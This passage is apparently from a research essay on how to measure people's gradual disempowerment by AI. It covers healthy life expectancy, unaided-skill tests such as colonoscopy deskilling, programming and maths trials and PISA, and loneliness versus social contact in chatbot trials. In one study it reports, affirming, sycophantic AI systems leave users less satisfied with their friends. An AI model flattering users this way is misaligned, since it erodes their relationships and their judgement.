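Tests of physical and mental ability detect decline long before death. To measure grip strength, an interviewer asks the respondent to squeeze a handheld device as hard as possible. To measure walking speed, the interviewer times the respondent walking a few metres at their usual pace. In the memory test that Onur and Velamuri describe, the interviewer reads out ten words and the respondent repeats as many as possible, once immediately and again after some other tests. The average combined score was 8.7 out of 20.

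Simple physical tests predict survival well. *Prognostic value of grip strength* (Leong and colleagues, 2015) followed almost 140,000 adults in 17 countries for about four years. The risk of dying was 16 per cent higher for every 5 kilograms less grip strength, and grip strength predicted death better than systolic blood pressure did. *Gait Speed and Survival in Older Adults* (Studenski and colleagues, 2011) pooled nine studies and found that the risk of death was 12 per cent lower for every extra 0.1 metres per second of walking speed.

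Test results often differ from people's own reports of their health. Cramm, Bornscheuer and colleagues (2015), in *The Health of India's Elderly Population*, studied 766 Indians aged 45 and over. Only 9 per cent rated their health as poor, but 57 per cent had worrying lung function, and 77 per cent of the women and 87 per cent of the men had a weak grip. Low expectations may explain some of this difference, but a test that 87 per cent of men fail may also have too strict a cut-off. Onur and Velamuri applied a different criterion to lung tests from the same survey and classified 43 per cent of people as having lung disease.

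Experts' standards can shift just as respondents' do. When American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017, the share of American adults classified as having the condition rose from about 32 to 46 per cent without any change in their blood pressure. Scoring people against the norm for their age can instead hide a decline that affects everyone, because the norm falls too. Researchers can avoid both problems by publishing the raw results in kilograms, metres per second and words remembered.

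Physical measurements also depend on frail people taking part. In the 2010 Indian survey, 1,683 people were interviewed, but only 1,311 completed the physical measurements. If the people who drop out are mostly the weakest, and their number grows, measured average grip strength can hold steady while the population gets weaker.

People also know things about their health that tests miss. A woman may notice that she tires more easily than she did last year well before a doctor can find the cause. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, who found that in the great majority of studies, people's ratings of their own health improved predictions of who would die.

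### Healthy life expectancy

Many governments want one figure that covers both how long people live and how well. Healthy life expectancy is the number of years a newborn could expect to live in good health if today's rates of death and illness continued. Researchers usually calculate it with a method the American statistician Daniel Sullivan published in 1971.

The method starts from a life table, which follows an imaginary group of newborns who die at each age at today's rate for that age. *SRS Abridged Life Tables 2016-2020*, from the Office of the Registrar General & Census Commissioner, India, gives such tables for the country and its larger states. Suppose, using invented figures, that of 1,000 newborns, 960 reach 40 and 860 reach 60. On average about 910 are alive during those twenty years, so the group lives about 910 × 20 = 18,200 years between those ages. Sullivan's step is to multiply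 the years lived at each age by the share of people of that age who are healthy.

| Age | Alive at start | Years lived | Share healthy | Healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 95% | 18,810 |
| 20–39 | 980 | 19,400 | 90% | 17,460 |
| 40–59 | 960 | 18,200 | 80% | 14,560 |
| 60–79 | 860 | 13,000 | 60% | 7,800 |
| 80–99 | 440 | 4,400 | 40% | 1,760 |
| Total | | 74,800 | | 60,390 |

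Dividing the totals by the 1,000 newborns gives a life expectancy of 74.8 years and a healthy life expectancy of 60.4. In symbols, if L is the number of years lived in an age band, h the share healthy and l₀ the number of newborns,

healthy life expectancy = Σ hL / l₀

Adaptation does not affect the L column, which comes from deaths, but it can affect the h column, which usually comes from a survey. Suppose that over twenty years the share of people who can walk half a kilometre falls by ten percentage points in the two oldest age bands. If researchers measure h by testing whether people can walk that far, healthy life expectancy falls by (0.1 × 13,000 + 0.1 × 4,400) / 1,000, or 1.7 years. If they instead ask people whether they are in good health, and people have come to expect to walk less well, healthy life expectancy stays at 60.4 years.

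The European Union's official version asks whether a health problem has limited people in activities that people usually do. This is more concrete than asking about good health, but what people usually do can change. If machines took over shopping, cooking and paperwork, fewer people would usually do these things, and those who had become unable to do them might stop counting themselves as limited.

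Reports can also distort the result in the other direction. *The Gap between Increasing Life Expectancy and Healthy Life Years* used reported illness and restricted activity to study healthy years in Indian states. A crude calculation that applies the 2025 rates of reported illness to all ages alike gives Kerala 45 healthy years (75.1 × 0.603) and India 61 (70.3 × 0.869). Kerala, the state where people live longest, would come out sixteen years behind the country as a whole, largely because a controlled case of high blood pressure counts as heavily as a disabling stroke. A good survey would separate these conditions and use Sullivan's age bands, but it would still need a measure of h that does not depend on how many doctors there are.

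### Health as a sign of AI-driven erosion

Health statistics would have advantages for detecting gradual disempowerment. Governments already collect them, the records go back decades, and a minister cannot easily dismiss a rising death rate as a matter of attitude. In the extreme case Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people can no longer secure basic necessities, deaths would certainly rise, but by then people would have little influence left to do anything about it.

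In the milder case the signal would probably come late, if it came at all. Alcohol usually takes many years to destroy a liver, and the share of people with chronic disease today depends on how they lived long ago. Even a large change is hard to interpret. Life expectancy among Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994 as the Soviet economy collapsed, but Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, attribute a large part of the deaths not to social breakdown but to the end of a campaign that had kept heavy drinkers alive for a few more years. If AI displaced work over two decades, researchers would have to separate its effects from those of new drugs, new medicines, epidemics and changes in diet. Comparing places that adopted AI early with similar places that adopted it late would help, but only with effects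 that stayed local.

AI will also probably make people healthier. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which involved about 106,000 women, radiologists screened half of them for breast cancer with the help of an AI system. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and needed 44 per cent fewer readings of the scans. Results from 2026 showed that slightly fewer cancers were found between screenings in the AI group, though the difference could have been due to chance. Earlier detection probably benefits the women, although some of the extra cancers might never have harmed them. Screening with AI would also raise recorded cancer by more than a quarter, so a statistician who looked only at diagnoses would think that health was getting worse, as in Kerala.

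The gains could be larger where doctors are scarce. About 17 per cent of older Biharis had undiagnosed high blood pressure, and cheap software could help health workers find and follow up these people. But software alone would not get everyone treated. Only about half of the Biharis who already had a diagnosis were taking medicine, and cost and distance keep many people from treatment.

Suppose AI adds five healthy years to the average life while ordinary people lose most of their say in how their country is run. Health statistics would accurately show the improvement in health. Publishing them separately from any measure of political influence would keep that improvement from obscuring the loss of influence.

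Whether the health gain offsets the loss is a question about values, and there is a strong case that it does. A woman whose cancer is caught by a scan at fifty may get thirty more years to do everything else she cares about, and she might gladly give up some influence over public decisions for them. But weighing one against the other makes sense only if people could not have had both. Swedish radiologists used AI to read mammograms, and this did not require any Swede to give up a vote. If a country could have had the same medicine and kept its citizens' influence, their longer lives do not justify the loss of influence. Citizens with less influence would also have less power to object if the institutions that kept them healthy stopped doing so.

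## Skills tested without AI assistance

Unaided performance is how well people do a task when the AI system they normally use is unavailable. Schools and employers rarely measure it, because they mostly look at what people produce, such as essays, working programs and answered letters. With the help of AI, this work can improve while the people get worse at the task. The only sure way to measure unaided performance is to test people without the system.

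Suppose a translator scores 70 out of 100 when she works alone and 80 with software. Ten years later she scores 50 alone and 95 with better software. Because she always works with the software, she and her clients see only the 15-point gain. She may well tell a survey that she is better at her job than ever, even though her unaided ability has fallen by 20 points. A questionnaire about capability might also miss this decline, since someone who agrees that she "can translate a contract" may be picturing herself using the software.

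### Internal and combined capabilities

Nussbaum's distinction between internal and combined capabilities helps describe what the translator has lost. An internal capability is a person's trained or developed ability, such as reading music or arguing a case. A combined capability is that ability together with the conditions for using it. A journalist under strict censorship has the internal capability to criticise the government but not the combined one.

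The translator has lost much of her internal capability to translate. Since a combined capability includes the internal one, she has also lost much of her combined capability to translate, however good the software is. But her combined capability to do business with people who write in French has grown. It now depends less on her training and more on an outside condition, that some company keeps supplying the software at a price she can afford. She still has to say what she wants and notice when a sentence makes no sense.

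Whether someone has an ability can depend on how it is described. A wheelchair user, for example, may be fully mobile although she cannot walk. How serious the translator's loss is therefore depends partly on which description matters to her. She may have lost nothing she cares about if she only ever wanted French customers, but if she loved finding the right word, she has lost something that mattered to her.

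### Losing an old skill

In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) describes a group of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team found that when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on some days. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations that 19 very experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients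 before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The review found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the share of women fell from 62 to 55 per cent. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised detection slightly. The drop also remained after a statistical adjustment for several such differences. Zhou's more worrying point is that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, so the drop might instead reflect shorter examinations in a busier clinic. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), which suggests that the doctors mostly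 missed the less dangerous growths.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

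| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower at the end than at the start, and the data are compatible with anything from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. A loss as large as the 31 per cent fall estimated in Poland therefore looks unlikely for them. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, which came on average about 17 months after the first. Ordinary practice in that time could have masked a small loss.

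Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Doctors who expect to have AI again soon may look less carefully without it. The Polish team offers a similar explanation, that doctors become less motivated and less focused without AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they had never come to rely on it.

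If the Polish doctors were inattentive rather than out of practice, a few weeks without AI might have restored their old detection rate. That would be a much smaller loss than the accountants', but researchers cannot distinguish the two with a single test. They would have to keep testing people after the AI was removed and record how long they took to recover. Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and found that detection without AI held steady. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, described this as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years anyway.

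Even a real loss of skill can be worth accepting. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without. Suppose a hospital gained those 8 points whenever it used AI and lost the Polish 6 points whenever it did not. If it used AI in a share *a* of examinations, the overall change in percentage points would be

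8a − 6(1 − a) = 14a − 6

This is positive when *a* is above 0.43. Patients would gain at a hospital that always used AI and lose at one that used it one day in three. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different patients. It may also overstate the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether the doctors who worked without AI in such trials had already got worse through using it in other examinations. If so, part of the 8 points comes from a decline in the comparison group.

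### Failing to acquire a new skill

The Polish doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. A beginner who uses AI from the first day has not built up skills to lose, so a study comparing her performance with a year earlier would find no decline. Researchers can detect what she has failed to learn only by comparing her with people who learnt without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used before, and gave half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the programmers without AI had made more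 errors and had to fix them. The AI group looked slightly better by output alone, since all 26 finished both tasks and four of the other 26 did not, but they were not significantly faster on average.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four programmers who let it write everything took 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. But the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious people who would have learnt more anyway.

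A larger trial among schoolchildren avoided this problem by assigning the kind of help at random. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes how Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 high-school students practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutor designed to make them work through the problem, or without AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In a later exam taken without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent worse than the group that had never had AI, while the tutor group did no worse. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools very successful.

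AI does not always leave people less able to work on their own. Tsipursky contrasts the maths trial with a field study suggesting that inexperienced employees kept what they had learnt with AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found this among customer-service agents whose AI system suggested replies. When the system broke down, agents who had worked with it still did better than before they had it. They had presumably read hundreds of good replies to recurring questions. Writing seems to fall between the maths and customer-service results. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's posts, emails and performance reviews, but the improvement disappeared when they next wrote alone.

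### Ability and effort

People perform worse after losing AI partly because they give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online. One group practised with a chatbot that had the answers, and the other practised without it. The chatbot was then removed without warning, and both groups faced the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and they lost no money for skipping or answering incorrectly.

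| Trial (people analysed) | Solved, never had AI | Solved, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial (305) | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second trial (585) | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants who had copied answers from the chatbot. The second trial tested everyone beforehand, and the gap was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first. The difference in skipping in the second trial could easily be due to chance.

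People are unlikely to forget fractions in fifteen minutes, but the group without AI had practised more, and those who had used AI may also have expected the work to be easier. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort than before. They compare this with adaptation to pleasures. A shifting reference point can hide a loss in satisfaction surveys, but here it would cause one, because people who find unaided work more tiresome will practise less and then find it even more tiresome.

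The participants took the test straight away, so it is unclear whether any of this lasts. But Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had studied with a chatbot still did worse later.

### People's own estimates

Surveys may not reliably measure how much skill people have lost or failed to gain, because people may misjudge it themselves. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 participants studied two topics with different kinds of AI help. With an ordinary chatbot, people felt they had understood a lot but learnt the least. Guided hints produced the most learning. People judged their own understanding most accurately when they had to write explanations for their future selves, which they also found more demanding.

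The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study judged their own learning more accurately, since those who had used AI reported learning less than the others. But they answered that question after the quiz, which may have shown them what they did not know, and most people who use AI at work never take such a quiz.

People can misjudge even the work they do with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments by Fernandes and colleagues that used questions from the American law school admission test. AI raised scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Misjudging AI's benefits could also lead people to rely on it more. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated how much time a chatbot would save them on simple tasks. Those assigned to use one became more mistaken and then chose AI more often.

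### Tests of whole populations

To track unaided performance, a country would need to test a new sample of people every few years, with the same questions and without AI. Two large OECD surveys come close to doing this.

PIAAC, the Survey of Adult Skills, tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving among people aged 16 to 65. The latest round, in 2022–23, covered about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies. Over about a decade, literacy clearly improved only in Denmark and Finland, and it stagnated or fell elsewhere. Interviewers bring the test to people's homes on a tablet and stay while they take it, which gives them little opportunity to use a chatbot. Much of the fieldwork took place before many people used chatbots, so the results are best treated as a baseline. Rounds are about ten years apart, so the next comparison would come in the mid-2030s.

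PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Pupils take it at school under supervision, so their scores should also be close to unaided performance. The 2025 round included 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies. The OECD (2026) reported that average reading and mathematics scores across OECD countries were the lowest ever recorded. The changes below are in PISA points. Pupils of this age typically gain about 20 points in a school year, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

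| | Average in 2025 | Change since 2022 | Change since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 461 | −14 | −28 |
| Mathematics | 463 | −9 | −22 |

About half of the ten-year fall in reading scores came in the last three years, when chatbots spread. The OECD reports that pupils also got worse at evaluating information in that time. But reading scores had been declining since about 2012, and mathematics scores fell most sharply after 2018. Science scores did not fall between 2022 and 2025, which would be odd if AI were weakening pupils' thinking in general. Pupils who used chatbots for tasks such as summarising texts did score lower in science on average, but struggling pupils may have more reason to want a summary. The OECD is cautious about causes, and mentions phones and a decline in reading for pleasure as possible explanations for the weaker reading.

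The great advantage of test scores over satisfaction reports is that they do not rise when people get used to knowing less. But scores also depend on effort, and a poor PISA result has few consequences for the pupil. If a generation came to find unaided reading tedious, its scores might fall before its ability did. Researchers could check for this by counting the questions that pupils skip or rush.

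The content of the tests can also change. PISA used to run every three years, with one delay during the pandemic, but is moving to a four-year cycle, as K-12 Dive reports. The 2029 round will add a test of media and AI literacy that simulates generative AI tools, according to Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. It makes sense to test these skills because pupils will need them. But if officials gradually replaced the old questions with ones that allow AI, on the grounds that nobody reads a long text alone any more, average scores could rise while unaided performance fell. The institution would, in a sense, have adapted, even though no pupil had changed how they answered. Keeping a fixed set of AI-free questions alongside the new ones would prevent this.

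Neither survey covers the skills of particular trades, and everyday records of AI use will not supply this information. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that dedicated learning platforms track what their users can do, but the general chatbots that students mostly use have no such measure built in. Supervised contests are one substitute. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) linked 10,419 users of a programming website, where nobody enforces a ban on AI, to the entry lists of two competitions that forbid AI and are supervised in person. Programmers who produce the same work with AI can differ greatly in skill, and Yao's results suggest that those who had used AI to practise got through the qualifying rounds, while those who had used it instead of practising did not. Because contestants are an unusual group, an employer in an ordinary trade could instead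 copy the design of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which tested people on logic puzzles without AI, then let them ask for help, then tested them without AI again.

Tests of unaided skill must be supervised. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. As AI use spread, an unsupervised online test would become less accurate and would probably show skills improving even if they were not.

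### Celestial navigation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with a chatbot, argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values, or to act on those values. It gives the example of a sailor who once fixed his position by the stars, buys a satellite receiver, stops practising, and after ten years can no longer use a sextant. His unaided performance has collapsed, but he knows better than ever where he is and still decides where to go. He also no longer spends his evenings on navigational calculations.

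This seems right about the sailor on an ordinary day, so a fall in unaided performance is not necessarily bad. The lost skill matters more when the receiver fails. If the screen goes blank, he at least knows he has a problem, and near land a chart and compass may get him home. It is worse if someone broadcasts a false signal and the receiver shows the wrong position, because he then has a false belief about where he is and has given up one way of discovering the error. So whether people need a skill to see accurately depends on how far they can trust the tool that replaced it, and that can change after they have lost the skill.

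A sailor who navigates by screen may not need to know how to use a sextant. He could catch a large error by comparing the position on the screen with the depth of the water and the shape of the coast, which takes far less training. Similarly, programmers may be able to stop writing code by hand and still check what AI writes. However, the group that used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study did worst at finding errors. A test meant to warn of disempowerment should therefore focus more on whether people can catch a tool's mistakes than on whether they can do everything the tool does.

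The number of other people who keep the skill also matters. One sailor can safely lose the ability to navigate by the stars if a navigator on a nearby ship still has it, but a failure that affects every satellite receiver in the area could leave many ships needing that skill at once. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. For skills like this, the share of people who can still do the task is more informative than the average score.

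Owners can also change a tool that works well. The US government runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. Today a sailor can compare GPS with the European Galileo system, but someone who asks a chatbot what her tenancy agreement allows may have only the agreement itself to check the answer against. If the company alters the chatbot to favour landlords, a tenant who can still read a long, tedious document has a chance of noticing, while one who has lost that ability will probably be as satisfied with the answer as she was before.

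## Relationships, loneliness and time with other people

When the old man gave up his car, he stopped driving to see his brother. Tests of health and skill would not show that loss, but questions about his relationships might. Structural questions cover how many people he sees, how often and for how many hours. Functional questions cover whom he could call on for a loan, a lift to hospital or help with a letter from the bank. Questions about felt quality cover how close he feels to people, or how lonely he is.

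These measures often give different results. The OECD's *Social Connections and Loneliness in OECD Countries* (2025) reports that on average 8 per cent of people have no close friends, 10 per cent feel unsupported, and 6 per cent had felt lonely most or all of the time in the previous four weeks. It warns that people who often meet others do not necessarily have good or supportive relationships.

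### Loneliness as a gap

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines loneliness as the distress that arises from a gap between the social connection people want and what they have, according to UN News' *Every hour, 100 people die of loneliness-related causes, UN health agency reports* (2025). In its simplest form, with zero as the minimum, the definition is

loneliness = contact wanted − contact had

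More contact lowers the result, but so does wanting less contact. The table gives invented figures for two people, in evenings a week spent with others.

| | Wanted | Had | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tom, ten years ago | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Tom today | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tom has lost his last evening of company and no longer feels lonely. A short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Ruth and Tom could both answer "hardly ever" to every question and get the lowest possible score. But if an interviewer asked how many people they saw last week, Ruth might say nine and Tom none. Asked who would look after them if they broke a hip, Ruth would name her daughter and two friends, and Tom could name no one.

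The full UCLA scale has 20 items, and adaptation can affect answers to some more than others. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) quotes two items. Tom would reject "I am unhappy doing so many things alone" because he is not unhappy about it, but he could hardly deny "I am no longer close to anyone".

Tom may have discovered that he likes solitude, or he may have given up on people. Guingrich and Graziano cite research suggesting that chronically lonely people may come to distrust others and lose the motivation to seek them out. Survey teams could detect such a change by asking people every year how much company they want as well as how much they have.

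### Isolation and mortality

Isolation may shorten people's lives even if they are content. In 2023, Fan Wang and colleagues pooled 90 studies of more than two million people and found that the risk of dying was 32 per cent higher among socially isolated people and 14 per cent higher among lonely people. But many isolated people are also lonely, so these averages don't show whether isolation harms people who don't mind it.

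To separate the effects of isolation and loneliness, researchers have to analyse both together. *The unique and synergistic effects of social isolation and loneliness* followed about 10,000 older people for twenty years. Isolated women had about a 15 per cent higher risk of dying than other women of the same age, health, income, education and loneliness. About 20 per cent of all the women died, so this amounts to two or three extra deaths per 100 women. Isolation seemed no more dangerous for women who also felt lonely, which suggests that isolated women who were not lonely ran much the same extra risk. Most of the risk came from having no partner or being in touch with their children less than once a month. Lonely women also died at a higher rate, but other risk factors explained the difference.

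Among older Mexicans, *Association of loneliness and social isolation with all-cause mortality* likewise found that isolation predicted death over three years and loneliness did not. Elovainio, Hakulinen and colleagues (2017), *Contribution of risk factors to excess mortality in isolated and lonely individuals*, found a similar pattern among nearly half a million British adults. Isolated people had a 73 per cent higher risk of dying, which fell to 26 per cent after adjustment for income, smoking, depression and other differences. Lonely people had a 38 per cent higher risk, which disappeared after the same adjustment.

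*Loneliness, Social Isolation and All-Cause Mortality in Older Adults* (Barnes, Tkatch and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 7,982 Americans aged 65 and over, the risk of death was 86 per cent higher for the severely lonely and 51 per cent higher for the moderately lonely. These figures are not adjusted for isolation, which often accompanies loneliness and may explain part of the higher risk.

Loneliness is a better guide to mental health. *Social isolation, loneliness and the relationship with serum biomarkers* cites a study by Smith and Victor in which moderate loneliness multiplied the odds of severe depressive symptoms by 6.6 and moderate isolation multiplied them by 2.3. (A gloomy mood could push up people's answers on both loneliness and depression, which would exaggerate the first figure.)

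None of these studies is an experiment. People who fall ill go out less and lose touch with friends, so illness may cause some of the isolation. Adjusting for health reduces this problem but can also hide real harm, because loneliness might kill people partly by making them depressed or leading them to smoke. Still, isolation could plausibly harm even a contented person, since someone who has a stroke alone at home may not be found for days.

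### Less contact, much the same feelings

*From loneliness to social connection* (WHO Commission on Social Connection, 2025) estimates that one in six people worldwide felt lonely between 2014 and 2023, and that loneliness led to 871,000 deaths a year between 2014 and 2019. The estimate of deaths is too high if illness causes much of the loneliness. A count of lonely people also leaves out anyone who, like Tom, is isolated without feeling lonely.

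The most relevant figures on slow decline are the OECD's for 21 European countries, where daily face-to-face contact with friends and family fell between 2006 and 2015 and again by 2022, while remote contact increased. Feelings of connection showed signs of decline only recently, possibly because of the pandemic. The Star's *Young and old are feeling alone* (2025) reports that the share of those aged 16 to 24 in daily contact with friends fell by nine percentage points between 2006 and 2015, and then from 44 to 36 per cent by 2022.

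People may have got used to seeing less of each other, and someone who was sixteen in 2022 had no memory of how often teenagers met in 2006, so had no reason to miss it. More cheerfully, messages and video calls may have made up for some of the lost visits, or the people they stopped seeing may mainly have been those they never much liked. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right, but a government that tracked only feelings would have missed a decade of falling contact.

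Time diaries depend less on respondents' judgement than a question about "close friends" does. In the American Time Use Survey, respondents report what they did the previous day and who was with them. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness used these diaries to show that average time alone rose from 285 minutes a day in 2003 to 309 in 2019. Time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, though the pandemic explains part of that drop.

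### Trials that measured feelings and contact

AI companions are a good test of these measures because they might make people less lonely without giving them any human company. A few large trials have recorded both how people felt about their social lives and how much time they spent with other people.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They varied the topics and whether people typed or talked, but everyone used the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, who either discussed personal matters with an AI system every other day or did not use one. Some of the systems affirmed whatever the user thought, while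 others stayed neutral or argued back. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day, and used a browser extension to block the sites.

| | Comparison | Feelings | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | after four weeks of ChatGPT, compared with before | slightly less lonely | slightly less |
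| Ibrahim and colleagues | affirming AI, compared with neutral AI | less satisfied with social life (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) | no difference in time |
| Zhao and colleagues | two weeks without AI, compared with one day | less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations | more in person, by 0.18 standard deviations |

In Fang and colleagues' chatbot trial, participants became less lonely but also socialized less with other people, so the loneliness scores alone would have made the chatbot look like a success. Both changes were tiny, and because the trial had no group that did not use AI, the season or a holiday could explain them. People who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialized less, but they chose how long to chat, so the extra chatting may not have been the cause.

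Ibrahim and colleagues found almost the reverse of Tom's case. People who talked to the affirming AI saw as much of others as before but found it less satisfying. They felt nearly as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and this accounted statistically for about two fifths of the fall in satisfaction. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to an affirming AI expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. The AI seems to have raised the standard by which they judged their friends. A satisfaction survey would record worse relationships even if their friends behaved as before.

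Zhao and colleagues' participants saw more people and felt less lonely. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than company. Some said that without it they asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. A functional question about whom people turn to for help would measure this change directly. The trial found no clear effect on emotional state or general psychological well-being, so a study that asked only about these would have missed the change in people's social lives. Two weeks after the trial, those who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely. However, participants knew which group they were in, and 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the other group.

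### Trials that measured mainly feelings

Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people spend ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. After 21 days, they found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or in "social health", a score based on questions such as whether people feel they belong in their community.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*) assigned 2,028 adults in Britain to AI systems that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. After four weeks of conversations every weekday, people with the warmer systems were no better or worse off socially than people with the colder ones, although they felt sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness and social connectedness with separate questionnaires,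 then combined them because the answers were highly correlated. The combined score is a reasonable summary of social health, but it could hide the change at issue here, in which people feel less lonely while becoming less connected. If loneliness improved by 0.2 standard deviations and connectedness worsened by 0.2, a score that weighted them equally would not change.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, by around 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. But the paired students had met briefly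 beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

### A year with chatbots

The longest studies did not assign anyone to use AI. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. A person whose chatbot use was by then one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each standard deviation less time with people went with well-being about 0.15 standard deviations lower. Through this route, a standard deviation more chatbot use was therefore associated with well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they cannot show whether the heavier chatbot use or the reduced time with people came first.

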